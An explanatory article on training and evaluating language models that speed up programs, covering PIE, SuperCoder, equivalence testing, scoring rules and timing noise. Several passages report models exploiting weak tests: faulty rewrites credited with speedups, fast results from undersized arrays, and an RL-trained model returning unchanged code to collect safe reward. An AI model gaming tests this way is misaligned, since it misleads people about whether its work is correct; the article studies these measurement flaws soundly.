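# Language models that optimize code for speed: how they are trained, checked and fooled

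## What counts as a faster program that still does the same thing?

Program optimization means rewriting a computer program so that it uses less of some resource, usually time or memory, but still produces the same results. Programmers do it by hand, and compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, have done much of it automatically for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have also trained large language models to do it. Compilers apply rules designed to preserve what a program does, but a language model writes code piece by piece, using probabilities learned from existing text, and offers no such assurance. Anyone who reports that a model made a program faster therefore has to show that the new program takes less time and also that it still does what the old one did, which is much harder to show.

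### From C source to an executable

A C compiler parses a program's source code and translates it into an intermediate representation (IR), a language between source code and machine code where most of the optimization happens. A series of compiler passes then runs over the IR, each making one kind of change, such as deleting code whose result is never used or replacing a call to a small function with the function's body. Next, the compiler chooses processor instructions and assigns values to registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. The output is assembly, a readable form of the machine instructions for one processor family (x86-64 in most of the work on language models). An assembler turns the assembly into binary code, and a linker joins that to library code to make an executable file.

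gcc, the GNU C compiler, has a setting for how much of this optimizing to do. At -O0 it does almost none. At -O3 it does a great deal, and gcc -O3 is the usual baseline for a model that is supposed to make programs faster. The yardstick is speedup, the old running time divided by the new one, so that 2× means the program takes half as long and 1× means nothing has changed. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, measured a mean speedup of 2.65× between -O0 and -O3 on 200 short competition programs, though they had deliberately picked programs that gain a lot from the compiler.

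Most of the changes -O3 makes are local. Integer division is slow, so gcc replaces a division by 3 with a multiplication by a large constant and a shift, which gives the same answer. It can also make a loop over an array of integers add eight of them with one instruction. The compiler must preserve the program's behavior on every input for which the language defines it, so it is more conservative than a human programmer. By default it will not reorder a sum of floating-point numbers, because that would slightly change the rounding. It also seldom changes the algorithm. If a program sorts a list by comparing every item with every other, the compiled program still makes all those comparisons, but somewhat faster. Choosing a better algorithm or a faster library function remains mostly the programmer's job. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) targets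 this gap with PIE, a dataset of speedups written by human programmers.

### Adding up the numbers from 1 to n

PIE's opening example is a pair of C++ programs that read a number n and print the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The slower one uses a loop, `for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)`, to add each i to a running total. The faster one prints `n*(n+1)/2`. The loop takes a number of steps proportional to n, written O(n), while the formula takes the same few steps however large n is, written O(1).

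This example is a slightly poor illustration of what compilers cannot do, because some compilers can replace the loop with a formula. In *When compilers surprise you*, the C++ developer Matt Godbolt (2025) compiled nearly the same loop (his stops one short of the upper bound) with two compilers. Gcc kept the loop but sped it up by taking two numbers per step and, at -O3, several in parallel. Clang, a compiler built on the LLVM toolkit, replaced the loop with a closed formula. A post in the Rust forum thread *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula* adds that Clang does the same for the `i <= n` form that PIE uses, but that a Rust `while` loop with the same condition remains a loop. So "seldom touches the algorithm" describes what compilers usually do, and whether it holds for a given loop depends on the compiler and on whether it recognizes the loop's form. Shypula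 and colleagues compiled everything with gcc, which presumably left the loop in place.

Clang's version differs from the formula a person would write. It checks that the input is positive, multiplies in 64-bit registers, halves the product, and then truncates the result to 32 bits. Godbolt guesses that the roundabout arithmetic is partly there to avoid overflow. PIE's faster program has neither the check nor the wider multiplication, and on some inputs it gives a different answer from the loop.

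To see which inputs, assume 32-bit integers throughout. Both programs declare n as an `int`, which is 32 bits wide on ordinary machines and holds values up to 2,147,483,647; let the loop's running total be an `int` as well, starting from zero. The largest n whose sum still fits is 65,535, so up to there the loop is right. The formula, however, multiplies before it halves, and the product n(n+1) is about twice the sum. It stops fitting at n = 46,341. C++ leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, but in practice the value usually wraps round to the other end of the range. With wrapping, the two programs print the following:

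| n | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 |
| 46,340 | 1,073,720,970 | 1,073,720,970 |
| 46,341 | 1,073,767,311 | −1,073,716,337 |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | −32,768 |
| 65,536 | −2,147,450,880 | 32,768 |

The two programs disagree for every n from −2 downwards, for a reason unrelated to overflow. When n = −5, the loop's condition fails immediately and the total stays at zero, whereas the formula multiplies −5 by −4 and halves the result to get 10.

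Whether this difference matters depends on which inputs the problem allows, and PIE's example gives no range. If n is always between 1 and 10,000, the programs give the same results and the formula is better. If n can reach 100,000, both programs are wrong, and a competent judge would have rejected the loop before anybody tried to speed it up. For positive n, the formula breaks a working program only when the upper limit on n is between 46,341 and 65,535, such as 50,000. That range would be much wider with a 64-bit running total, because the loop would be right for n in the billions while the formula, whose product would still be 32 bits wide, would fail from 46,341.

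In the 32-bit case, going from O(n) to O(1) would hardly change the measured running time over the range where the loop is correct. At one addition per clock cycle, a 3 GHz processor does 65,535 additions in about 22 microseconds, and starting the program probably takes longer than that.

### What a test suite establishes

A new program P′ is strictly equivalent to an old program P if P′(x) = P(x) for every allowed input x. Most work on language models uses a weaker standard, test-based equivalence, under which two programs count as the same if they give the same outputs on a finite set of test inputs. Shypula et al. and Wei et al. both accept a program if and only if it passes every test.

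For the sum programs, a tester who tries 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sees no difference. Any test from 46,341 to 65,535 exposes the overflow, and any test at −2 or below exposes the other fault. Both teams draw their programs from CodeNet, IBM's collection of competitive-programming submissions, which according to Shypula and colleagues has four tests per problem on average. If a tester drew four values of n at random between 1 and 65,535, each would have a 29% chance of landing where the formula overflows, and all four would miss with a probability of one in four. With a hundred random values a miss is practically impossible, which is a good argument for adding tests, as Shypula and colleagues did (the median problem in their test set has 104). Real test inputs are not uniformly random, though, because people like small round numbers. Tests between 1 and 65,535 also cannot find the fault at −2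 and below, however many there are.

Measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the code doesn't help much here either. A common measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute at least once. A single test with n = 1 executes every line of both programs, so line coverage is 100%, yet the test detects neither fault.

Tests also need expected outputs, and their source determines what "the same" means. Wei and colleagues ran the original program on each input and recorded what it printed, because many CodeNet submissions are incorrect. Such a test checks whether the new program matches the old one, including its errors. If the loop were the original and 65,536 one of the inputs, the expected output would be −2,147,450,880, and a rewrite that printed the true sum would fail. This is arguably the right standard for an optimizer, whose job is to preserve behaviour,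 but it doesn't test whether the program solves the problem.

### What a proof establishes

Program equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. For any program Q, we can write a program A that prints 0 and stops, and a program B that runs Q, discards its output, and then prints 0 and stops. A and B are equivalent exactly when Q halts. A tool that decided equivalence for all pairs of programs would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

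The theorem rules out a single method that works for all pairs of programs, but a person or a machine can still settle many particular pairs. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could also try every input. This is easy for the sum programs with n from 1 to 65,535, where it takes about two billion additions in total. But a program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and most programs read more than two numbers.

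A formal equivalence check compares two programs without running them on each input. A tool translates both programs into logical formulas, and an automated solver searches for an allowed input on which their outputs differ. If the solver finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the programs agree on all allowed inputs, including those that nobody thought of testing. It may also run out of time before reaching either result. Even a successful proof depends on how accurately the tool describes the language and the machine, and it covers only the inputs that the user declared to be allowed. If the declared range is 1 to 10,000, a solver can in principle correctly prove the two sum programs equivalent. If all 32-bit integers are allowed, it should find a counterexample.

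Loops are the main obstacle to proving equivalence. A loop may run any number of times, but the solver needs a formula of fixed size, so many tools copy out the loop's body up to some limit and prove equivalence only for runs that stay within it. With a limit of 100 rounds, a check of the sum programs would find the fault at −2 immediately, since the loop there runs zero times. It would miss the overflow at 46,341, and if the user had excluded negative inputs, it would report success. Assembly is harder still. Wei and colleagues state that the best existing equivalence checkers for assembly cannot handle the branching and looping in their programs, and they give this as a limitation of their reliance on tests.

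### How candidates earn a score, and how models learn from it

A model's output is often wrong or slower than the original, and a score has to deal with that. Both teams use a fallback to baseline:

speedup = (old time) / (new time), if the new program passes every test and is faster;
speedup = 1, otherwise.

Scoring an incorrect or slower rewrite as 1× makes practical sense, because a user can discard it and keep the old program. But the average speedup can then never fall below 1×, and very different models can have the same average. A model that breaks nine programs out of ten and makes the tenth 11× faster averages 2×, the same as a model that doubles the speed of all ten. The average should therefore be reported with the share of programs that are still correct. This scoring also assumes that someone detects the bad rewrites. If the tests miss a fault, the incorrect program is credited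 with its full speedup.

A language model samples its output, so it can produce many different candidates for the same program. Best-of-N sampling takes N of them and keeps the fastest one that passes the tests. This usually raises the score a good deal without changing the model. It also makes thorough tests more important, because a program can be fast by leaving out necessary work. If the candidates included a closed formula with Clang's safeguards and one without them, and the test inputs were too small to expose the difference, best-of-N would tend to keep the one without, because the safeguards take time.

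Training changes the model's internal numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers show the model example answers, such as a slow program paired with a faster version, and adjust those numbers so that it becomes more likely to produce such answers. The faster versions must therefore exist before training starts. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model writes a candidate program, and an automatic procedure compiles it, runs the tests, measures the time and computes a reward. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This suits a task with many good solutions and no single correct one, which is how Wei and colleagues describe theirs. But the model learns from whatever the procedure rewards, so if the tests miss a fault, the program scores higher than it should and RL makes the model more likely to write programs with that fault again.

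### Superoptimizers, and three ways to use a model

The idea of searching for a faster program, instead of applying a fixed list of rules, is older than language models. A superoptimizer takes code that a compiler has already optimized and searches the possible programs for the fastest one that behaves identically. Earlier superoptimizers were limited to small programs partly because the search space grows exponentially. With a hundred choices for each instruction, there are 10 billion sequences of five instructions and 10<sup>30</sup> of fifteen. They also relied on formal checks of correctness, which are difficult for code with loops. According to Wei and colleagues, the field's usual datasets hold at most 25 programs or consist of loop-free toy examples of 2 to 15 instructions, whereas their own programs average 130 lines of assembly and include loops. Most earlier work was loop-free,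 though they cite a 2017 paper on superoptimizing loops for Google's Native Client. They handled larger programs by having a language model propose candidates and by testing those candidates instead of proving them correct.

From 2023 to 2025, researchers applied language models at three different points between source code and executable. Shypula and colleagues used pairs of slower and faster C++ programs, each pair by the same programmer, to train models that rewrite source code. Meta's LLM Compiler, from 2024, chooses which compiler passes to run and in what order, and its designers aimed more for smaller programs than for faster ones. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train SuperCoder, which rewrites the assembly that gcc -O3 produces.

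## How did models learn from programmers' own speedups?

Programming contests produce many slower and faster solutions to the same problems, and researchers tried to learn from them before PIE. *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency* (Chen, Tarlow and colleagues, 2022) used Python programs from Google Code Jam, a contest in which tens of thousands of people had answered about 180 questions. The median solution took more than twice as long to run as one at the 90th percentile for speed. The researchers made about 806,000 training pairs by matching programs that had similar text but running times that differed by a factor of at least 1.2. A model learned 64 kinds of edit from these pairs. One kind might add a heap (a data structure that makes the smallest item quick to find), and another might turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

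Chen and colleagues replaced names and strings with generic placeholders so that the model wouldn't learn trivial changes such as renaming variables. The edited programs could no longer run, so the researchers could neither test nor time what the model wrote. They scored its output by how closely the text resembled known faster solutions. Their model averaged 0.76 for correctness on this scale, against 0.57 for a standard model trained on the same pairs, but a program can closely resemble a correct solution and still be wrong. They offered the output as hints for programmers. The programs in PIE, which Shypula and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published at the ICLR conference in 2024, still run, so users can check whether a rewritten program is correct and whether it is faster.

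### From submissions to pairs

PIE starts with one user's submissions to one CodeNet problem, in the order in which the user sent them. Shypula and colleagues dropped every program that the contest's automatic judge had rejected as wrong or too slow. They then matched each remaining program with every later one by the same user, and kept a pair if

(old time − new time) / old time > 10%.

Suppose a user submits three accepted programs that take 100, 95 and 60 milliseconds, in that order. The second program is only 5% faster than the first, so that pair is dropped. The third takes 40% less time than the first and 37% less than the second, so both of those pairs are kept, and the third program is the faster one in each.

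CodeNet records a running time for each submission, but these times are inconsistent. In one case, the times for two identical programs differed by a factor of 2.44. The team therefore timed everything again in gem5, a processor simulator that gives the same time on every run. This took more than 42 million simulations.

The result was 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems, 2,544 validation pairs from 77 problems, and 978 test pairs from 41 problems. No problem appears in more than one set, so a model cannot do well on the test set by repeating a fast solution it saw during fine-tuning. It may still have seen one before then, since CodeNet was already public when companies were collecting training text for their large models. The test set is also less varied than 978 unrelated pairs would be, because it has an average of 24 pairs per problem.

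### The tests behind "correct"

CodeNet has only a handful of tests per problem, so Shypula and colleagues added more from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes solutions to contest problems. They say a fine-tuned language model generated these tests, but *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes making extra tests by mutating existing inputs. The added tests help catch wrong programs that would otherwise pass as correct. In AlphaCode's own data, the rate at which wrong programs passed fell from 62% to 4% after extra tests and some filtering.

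The 4% may not hold for PIE. AlphaCode's developers also threw out validation and test problems whose tests covered too little, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* warns that a high average number of tests does not make them exhaustive, because several may examine similar cases. PIE's team removed a few tests that took more than two minutes in the simulator, which left a median of 82.5 tests per training problem, 75 per validation problem and 104 per test problem. The removed tests presumably had the largest inputs, which tend to expose integer overflows and undersized arrays. When the team examined 120 of their best model's edits by hand, they found that ten owed their speed to smaller arrays, and they took this as a sign that the tests might not cover every case.

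### Putting the pairs in the prompt

The simplest experiments involved no training. Shypula and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with CodeLlama, Meta's family of open code models, at 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first gave each model a slow program and an instruction to improve its performance. Counting the best of eight attempts at each program, GPT-3.5 reached a mean speedup of 1.54× and GPT-4 only 1.31×.

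Few-shot prompting puts examples before the request, here two randomly chosen pairs of slow and fast programs. It helped GPT-4 a little (1.44×) and made GPT-3.5 worse (1.38×), possibly because a model that always sees the same two examples keeps trying the same two optimizations. Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes a strategy before the program, brought GPT-3.5 to 1.60×, the best result of this group. It also made single answers less reliable. GPT-4's first attempt was correct for 93% of programs under a plain instruction, but only 63% when it wrote a strategy first.

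Retrieval worked much better. The team used a model to turn each program into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code, and put the four training pairs nearest to the slow program into the prompt. GPT-4 then reached a 3.93× speedup in eight attempts. The nearest pair can be a loose match. In one example, the slow program shortens a string to N characters and adds three dots, while the retrieved pair counts runs of identical characters. But the faster program in that pair replaces C++ streams with C's quicker input functions, a change that would carry over to almost any contest program.

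### Training on the pairs

Shypula and colleagues fine-tuned one version of CodeLlama on all 77,967 pairs and another on a "high-quality" subset of 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, at most four per problem. The full set includes many small improvements alongside the big ones, and has far more pairs for some problems than for others.

With eight attempts, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama achieved a larger speedup after training on the small set (3.43×) than on the full one (2.71×). With a single attempt, its speedup was slightly smaller (1.43× against 1.52×), although it was correct more often. So training on fewer, carefully chosen examples led to faster code from this model only when it was sampled repeatedly. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned only on the small set because of cost, and its speedup with eight attempts rose from 2.19× with retrieval to 6.74× with fine-tuning, the largest increase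 of any model.

These gains required changing all of a model's parameters. The team also tried LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama reached only a 1.17× speedup. They suspect that LoRA works best when a model already has some skill at the task, which these models lacked.

#### Performance tags

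Another weakness of the full dataset is that a pair doesn't show whether the faster program is excellent or only less slow than the one before it. Shypula and colleagues therefore ranked all the solutions to each problem by speed and added a tag to each training prompt. If the faster program in the pair was among the top 10% of solutions, the tag was 10/10. The next 10% got 9/10, and so on down to 1/10. At test time, the prompt always asked for 10/10.

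The model trains only on human programs, and the tag is a few extra characters in the prompt. Training pushes the model to imitate a program tagged 3/10 just as closely as one tagged 10/10. The model learns which kind of program tends to follow each tag, and the researchers then ask for the best kind by putting 10/10 in the prompt. The tag differs from a reward in reinforcement learning, which depends on how the model's own programs perform. If the model answers a 10/10 prompt with a program that crashes, the failure has no effect on its training.

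The tags nearly doubled the average single-attempt speedup of the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, from 1.52× to 2.95×, but the share of correct programs fell from 55.42% to 38.55%. Because an incorrect program scores 1×, the correct ones must have averaged about 1.9× without tags and about 6.1× with them. The tagged model scores higher despite breaking more programs because its correct rewrites are much faster and a broken program is scored no worse than an unchanged one. A user who can't detect the incorrect rewrites would probably prefer the model without tags.

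The team suspected that always asking for 10/10 leaves the model too few options for some programs. Using the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, they compared six attempts tagged 10/10 with six split evenly among 10/10, 9/10 and 8/10. The model produced a correct program for 64.36% of the test set with the mixed tags, compared with 59.95% when every tag was 10/10. This fits their explanation, but any change that made the six attempts more varied might have had a similar effect.

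#### Synthetic pairs

The last method made new training data. Shypula and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 two contest problems with solutions and asked for a novel program that takes the same input as the second but gives different output. Of 10,000 attempts, 6,553 behaved unlike anything in PIE, and grouping those with identical outputs left 3,314 distinct programs. The team then had a GPT-3.5 already fine-tuned on PIE try to speed these up. They kept only results at least 5× faster, with at most three near-duplicates of each, which gave them 1,485 synthetic pairs to add to the 4,085 human ones.

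The extra synthetic pairs raised GPT-3.5's speedup from 2.70× to 3.02× with one attempt, but only from 6.74× to 6.86× with eight. To test whether the gain came simply from having more pairs, the team trained another copy on 5,793 human pairs, slightly more than the combined set, and its single-attempt results got worse. The synthetic pairs evidently added some variety, most of which eight attempts would have produced anyway.

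### One attempt or eight

Best-of-8 sampling raises the scores so much that neither the single-attempt figure nor the best-of-8 figure should appear without the other.

| Model and method | Speedup, one attempt | Correct | Speedup, best of 8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 1.20× | 80.67% | 1.54× | 98.77% |
| GPT-4, retrieval | 2.53× | 79.35% | 3.93× | 95.71% |
| CodeLlama 13B, all pairs | 1.52× | 55.42% | 2.71× | 75.46% |
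| CodeLlama 13B, 4,085 pairs | 1.43× | 70.55% | 3.43× | 85.07% |
| CodeLlama 13B, all pairs with tags | 2.95× | 38.55% | 5.65× | 70.96% |
| GPT-3.5, 4,085 pairs | 2.70× | 59.10% | 6.74× | 95.40% |
| GPT-3.5, with synthetic pairs | 3.02× | 61.55% | 6.86× | 95.09% |

The best model gets 61.55% of programs right on the first attempt. If each attempt independently had that chance, all eight would fail for about one program in 2,000. They actually fail for about one in twenty, so the errors must cluster on certain programs where further attempts help little. Reaching 95.09% with eight attempts also requires a test suite to pick out the correct candidates. Without one, a user gets the figures for one attempt.

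The programmers' average speedup in the test pairs is 3.66×, and the model exceeds it only with repeated sampling. That average may understate what the programmers could have achieved, because someone whose program the judge has already accepted has little reason to make it as fast as possible, and the later submission in a pair may not be that person's fastest. However, every human rewrite was correct, because the dataset includes only correct ones.

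### Where the rewrites failed

Shypula and colleagues also sorted the failures of their best model, the GPT-3.5 trained with synthetic pairs. Of the generated programs that were not both correct and at least 10% faster than the original, about 12.5% did not compile, and another 57% compiled but failed one or more tests. The remaining 30% were correct but slower, equally fast, or less than 10% faster.

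Most of the wrong programs were clearly wrong. Nearly half of those that compiled but failed a test failed at least 95% of their tests, and even CodeNet's original four tests would catch nearly all of these. The dangerous programs are those that fail on only a few inputs. About 7% of the failing programs failed a quarter or fewer of their tests. This analysis leaves out faulty programs that passed every test, because they count as successes.

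Longer programs were harder to rewrite correctly. Program length had a mild negative correlation with the model's accuracy (−0.26) and a weaker one with speedup (−0.11). All of these programs are short, with a median of 362 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in the test set, so the correlations give little idea of how the model would do on a program of several thousand lines.

### Did the model beat the best programmers?

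The boldest claim for PIE is that a model set "a new upper limit" on speed for the dataset, with a 9.64× speedup against 9.56× for humans. To get these figures, Shypula and colleagues took the fastest program that any contestant had submitted for each of the 41 test problems, out of 118,841 accepted solutions, and compared it with the fastest of the model's programs, out of 39,129. They had raised the model's number of attempts to 40 per slow program.

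In the model's favor, it had fewer tries than the humans, roughly 950 per problem against 2,900. But the contest's judge had accepted the human solutions, while the model's programs only had to pass PIE's tests, which left out the slowest ones. Such gaps in testing matter more when only the fastest of 950 candidates counts. The margin is only 0.8%, and a manual check had already found ten doubtful speedups in a sample of 120. It seems safer to call the result a tie, which is still remarkable for a 2023 model that averaged a 1.54× speedup before it was given PIE's examples.

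### What newer models do with the same pairs

By 2025, prompting had overtaken those fine-tuned models. Anupam, Shypula and Bastani (2025), in *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, changed two things about retrieval. They had a model describe each program's algorithm in a sentence and looked for training pairs with similar descriptions, so matches depended less on how the code looked. They also repeated the process four times, each time trying eight new candidates based on the fastest correct program so far. DeepSeek 3.2 reached a 9.18× speedup this way and GPT-4o reached 8.03×. The 9.18× comes from 32 candidates per program and timing on five tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 6.86×.

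The comparisons within their study are more informative. With 32 attempts but no examples, DeepSeek 3.2 reached a 2.89× speedup and GPT-4o reached 2.31×, both below the 3.63× that the original programmers achieved on the same 973 programs. Newer models had improved at the task but still gained a lot from seeing how people had sped up similar programs. Anupam and colleagues also tried having a model break each human rewrite into single steps, then retrieving those steps as examples instead of whole rewrites. GPT-4o's speedup dropped to 6.08×, but its edits were 17% smaller and presumably easier for a programmer to review.

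The team also checked correctness more closely than most. When they let GPT-4o's search pick the fastest program at each step whether or not it was correct, it ended up with a wrong one in only 5 of 973 cases. That count relied on PIE's tests, so they also ran CBMC, a tool that checks whether two programs are equivalent up to a bound, on ten of DeepSeek's rewrites. CBMC confirmed that eight were equivalent within that bound. The other two differed only in minor ways, such as extra line breaks, which the tests had evidently allowed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the team had to rewrite the programs by hand for CBMC and skip any that made it run out of memory.

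In *ECO*, Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model explain why the faster program in each of the 4,085 pairs was faster. They turned groups of similar explanations into rules for finding known kinds of waste in a new program, such as a recursive function that keeps recomputing the same values. With the resulting advice in its prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini achieved a 7.81× speedup, compared with 1.99× from an ordinary request.

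### Faults in the test set

Kim and colleagues found the problems in PIE's full test set severely unbalanced, so they drew a more even sample of 255 programs, but with only ten tests each. *MaxCode* (2026) also objects that the set's 978 pairs come from just 41 problems. It took the slowest solution to each problem, then the second slowest, and so on up to 100 programs. That spreads the sample more evenly but favors programs with the most room for improvement. *PerfCoder* (2025) keeps all 978 programs and checks each rewrite on 20 tests. "Correct on PIE" can therefore mean passing 10, 20 or about 100 tests, and averages from different papers can't be fairly ranked against one another.

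Some of the tests were faulty as well. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran PIE's own programs on PIE's tests and discarded programs that didn't compile or that failed too many tests. They then deleted every test that any remaining program failed, judging those tests inconsistent or unreliable. If a slow program fails one of its own tests, a rewrite that preserves its behavior perfectly fails too, and PIE marks the rewrite as incorrect. Deleting the test fixes this, but it removes a good test if the program was at fault. After these and other filters, 878 programs remained for evaluation.

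Ramasubramanian and colleagues used only the slow programs, because they trained by reinforcement learning and didn't need human answers to imitate. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites from their small model, Qwen3-1.7B, were wrong, and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. The reward was the speedup for a correct rewrite and zero for a wrong one. Under two standard training methods, GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to return the slow program unchanged, which is always correct and gets a reward of about 1. More than 98% of its outputs were then correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts gave no speedup. A third method, which gives extra weight to rare high rewards, kept the model trying riskier rewrites, and the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7× speedup.

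## When is a measured speedup real?

Speedup is the original program's running time divided by the new program's, so a model that returns a program unchanged should score exactly 1×. On an ordinary computer it often doesn't, because two timings of the same program rarely agree. Other software may be using the processor, the processor's clock speed changes, and the program's data may or may not already be in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.

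Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs to measure how much apparent speedup comes from timing noise. They used Hyperfine, a tool that runs a program repeatedly and averages the times. The mean speedup was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. CodeNet's records include two identical submissions whose times differ by a factor of 2.44. Based on those times, the pair would count as a 59% cut in running time, far above the 10% that PIE requires, and a model trained on such pairs would learn to treat an unchanged copy as an optimization.

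Part of the 1.12× comes from averaging ratios. If one copy happens to take twice as long as the other, the speedup is either 2× or 0.5×, depending on which copy was slow, and those average 1.25×. But if a ratio r and its inverse 1/r are equally likely, the mean cannot exceed √(1 + 0.36²), or about 1.06×, so the rest must have another cause. Perhaps the second copy usually ran with its data already in the cache, or the team scored readings below 1× as 1×, as it did in its main results.

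### Timing in a simulator

PIE avoids this noise because Shypula and colleagues timed its programs in the gem5 simulator. Gem5 follows a program's instructions through a model of the processor's caches, memory and arithmetic units, and counts the clock cycles they would take. It calculates the running time from that count, so other work on the computer running gem5 doesn't affect the result. A copy of a deterministic program therefore scores exactly 1×. Researchers can also use gem5 to time programs for ARM or RISC-V processors that they don't own.

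Simulation takes a lot of computing because detailed simulators typically run thousands of times slower than the chips they imitate. If each of PIE's 42.8 million simulations took ten seconds, one processor core would need about 13.5 years. The team notes that its two-minute limit on each simulation may introduce slight variability, presumably because a program near the limit might finish on an idle computer but not on a busy one. It also notes that a different limit could change the results.

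Repeatable times can still be inaccurate. The simulated chip is an Intel Skylake, a design from 2015, and if gem5 runs some operation faster than the real chip would, the error is the same on every run, so averaging can't reveal it. For example, if memory is faster in the simulator than on a real machine, a rewrite that looks up results in a large table instead of calculating them could be faster in gem5 but slower in practice. Shypula and colleagues report no comparison of gem5's times with those of a real chip. Their largest speedups, such as those from replacing a long loop with a formula, should carry over to almost any machine, but speedups barely above the 10% threshold might not.

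### Timing on a real machine

Wei and colleagues also used Hyperfine to time SuperCoder's assembly on real hardware. They discarded the first three runs, which warm up the caches, and averaged the next ten. They averaged their main results over five evaluations, and SuperCoder's mean speedup was 1.46× (95% confidence interval ± 0.12).

They report no identical-program control, and the confidence interval can't replace one. It shows how much the average varies between evaluations, so an error that raises all five equally doesn't widen it. The untrained model they started from averaged 1.10×, which is below the average for identical programs in PIE's control. Still, its scores don't look much like noise, which would more likely have produced small gains on many programs. At least three quarters of its programs scored 1.00×, so the others must have averaged at least 1.4×.

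An easy control is to score programs without changing them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerate Bench*, where they also had AI agents speed up the same 32 scientific programs. The unchanged programs scored from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. A 1.1× speedup on that system is much better evidence of a faster program than the same figure on a system where identical programs average 1.12×.

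Timing unmodified programs as a control may underestimate the noise in the optimized ones. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly timed one heavily optimized program, the typical spread was 34% of the mean time, compared with 3.5% for the original program. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly affects a program that runs for a minute, but it can double the measured time of one that runs for a few milliseconds.

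Other teams have tried different ways to get steadier measurements. *SysLLMatic* (2025) uses two warm-up runs and five timed ones, and acknowledges that some noise may remain. *Lessons Learned* (2025) points out that a fixed number of runs can be too few for very short programs, and uses a tool called Nanobench that adjusts the number to the program's running time and variability. *COFFE* (2025) counts executed instructions instead of measuring time, and averages twelve measurements after dropping the highest and the lowest. Instruction counts are steadier than times, but a program with fewer instructions can still be slower, because a division takes much longer than an addition and fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles.

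Averaging works best when the errors in different runs are independent. If another job slows the computer for a minute, it may slow all ten runs of one program and none of the other's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding from cloud computing that testers could detect a 10% slowdown only when they ran both versions on the same rented machine in random order. With random order, a temporary slowdown tends to affect both versions.

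### How scoring turns noise into gain

Noise does more damage when a scoring rule keeps the lucky readings and drops the unlucky ones. Suppose a model returns a program unchanged, and each timing gives a speedup of either 0.8× or 1.25× with equal chance. The average reading is

(0.8 + 1.25) / 2 = 1.025.

With fallback to baseline, a reading of 0.8× counts as 1×, so the average rises to

(1 + 1.25) / 2 = 1.125.

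Now suppose the model returns eight unchanged copies and the researchers keep the fastest. They get 1.25× unless all eight readings are 0.8×, which happens once in 256 times:

1.25 × 255/256 + 1 × 1/256 ≈ 1.249.

A model that has done nothing appears to have cut the running time by a fifth.

Averaging several runs reduces all of these errors. Averaging ten independent timings per copy shrinks the typical error by a factor of √10, from about 22% to 7%. The score with fallback then falls to about 1.03×, and the best-of-8 score to about 1.1×.

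Researchers can remove the effect of selection entirely by timing the chosen program again and reporting only the new reading. The first reading was probably a lucky one, since that is why they chose the program, but the second has the same chance of being low as any other. In the example with single timings, this gives the following averages:

| Scoring method for the unchanged program | Apparent speedup |
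|---|---|
| One copy, no fallback | 1.025× |
| One copy, with fallback | 1.125× |
| Best of 8, with fallback | 1.249× |
| Best of 8, new timing of the winner, with fallback | 1.125× |
| Best of 8, new timing of the winner, no fallback | 1.025× |

The remaining 2.5% comes from taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios, since (0.8 + 1.25) / 2 = 1.025. A geometric mean removes it, because √(0.8 × 1.25) = 1. If researchers use fallback, they should use one set of timings to decide whether to keep the old program and a different set to measure the gain.

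In gem5, an unchanged copy always scores exactly 1×, so PIE's best-of-8 results don't have this bias. Wei and colleagues choose the fastest correct candidate on real hardware and don't describe timing it again. They average ten runs, so noise probably explains only a small part of the increase from 1.46× with one attempt to 1.93× with eight.

Timing the winning program again doesn't help if the baseline time, measured on the original program, was wrong. When Liu and colleagues raised every recorded baseline time by 1%, 50 of their 625 correct submissions (8%) went from earning nothing to receiving a positive score. The effect on overall averages seems much smaller. In a separate analysis, they gave no credit for savings below 1%, and no agent's average changed by more than 0.09 percentage points.

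### Why very short programs are hard to speed up

Before a program does any useful work, the operating system has to create a process for it and load its code and libraries. A tool that times the whole run includes this start-up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on speedup. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

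overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The overall speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. If a program spends half its time starting up, optimizing the rest can give a speedup of at most 2×.

The table assumes that start-up takes one millisecond:

| Time for the actual work | Measured speedup if the work becomes 10× faster | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 ms | 1.02× | 1.02× |
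| 1 ms | 1.82× | 2× |
| 9 ms | 5.26× | 10× |
| 99 ms | 9.17× | 100× |

The first row shows the sum loop at n = 65,535, where ordinary timing noise would hide the formula's 2% gain. PIE's speedups might shrink on a real machine for the same reason, if start-up takes a larger share of the running time there than in gem5.

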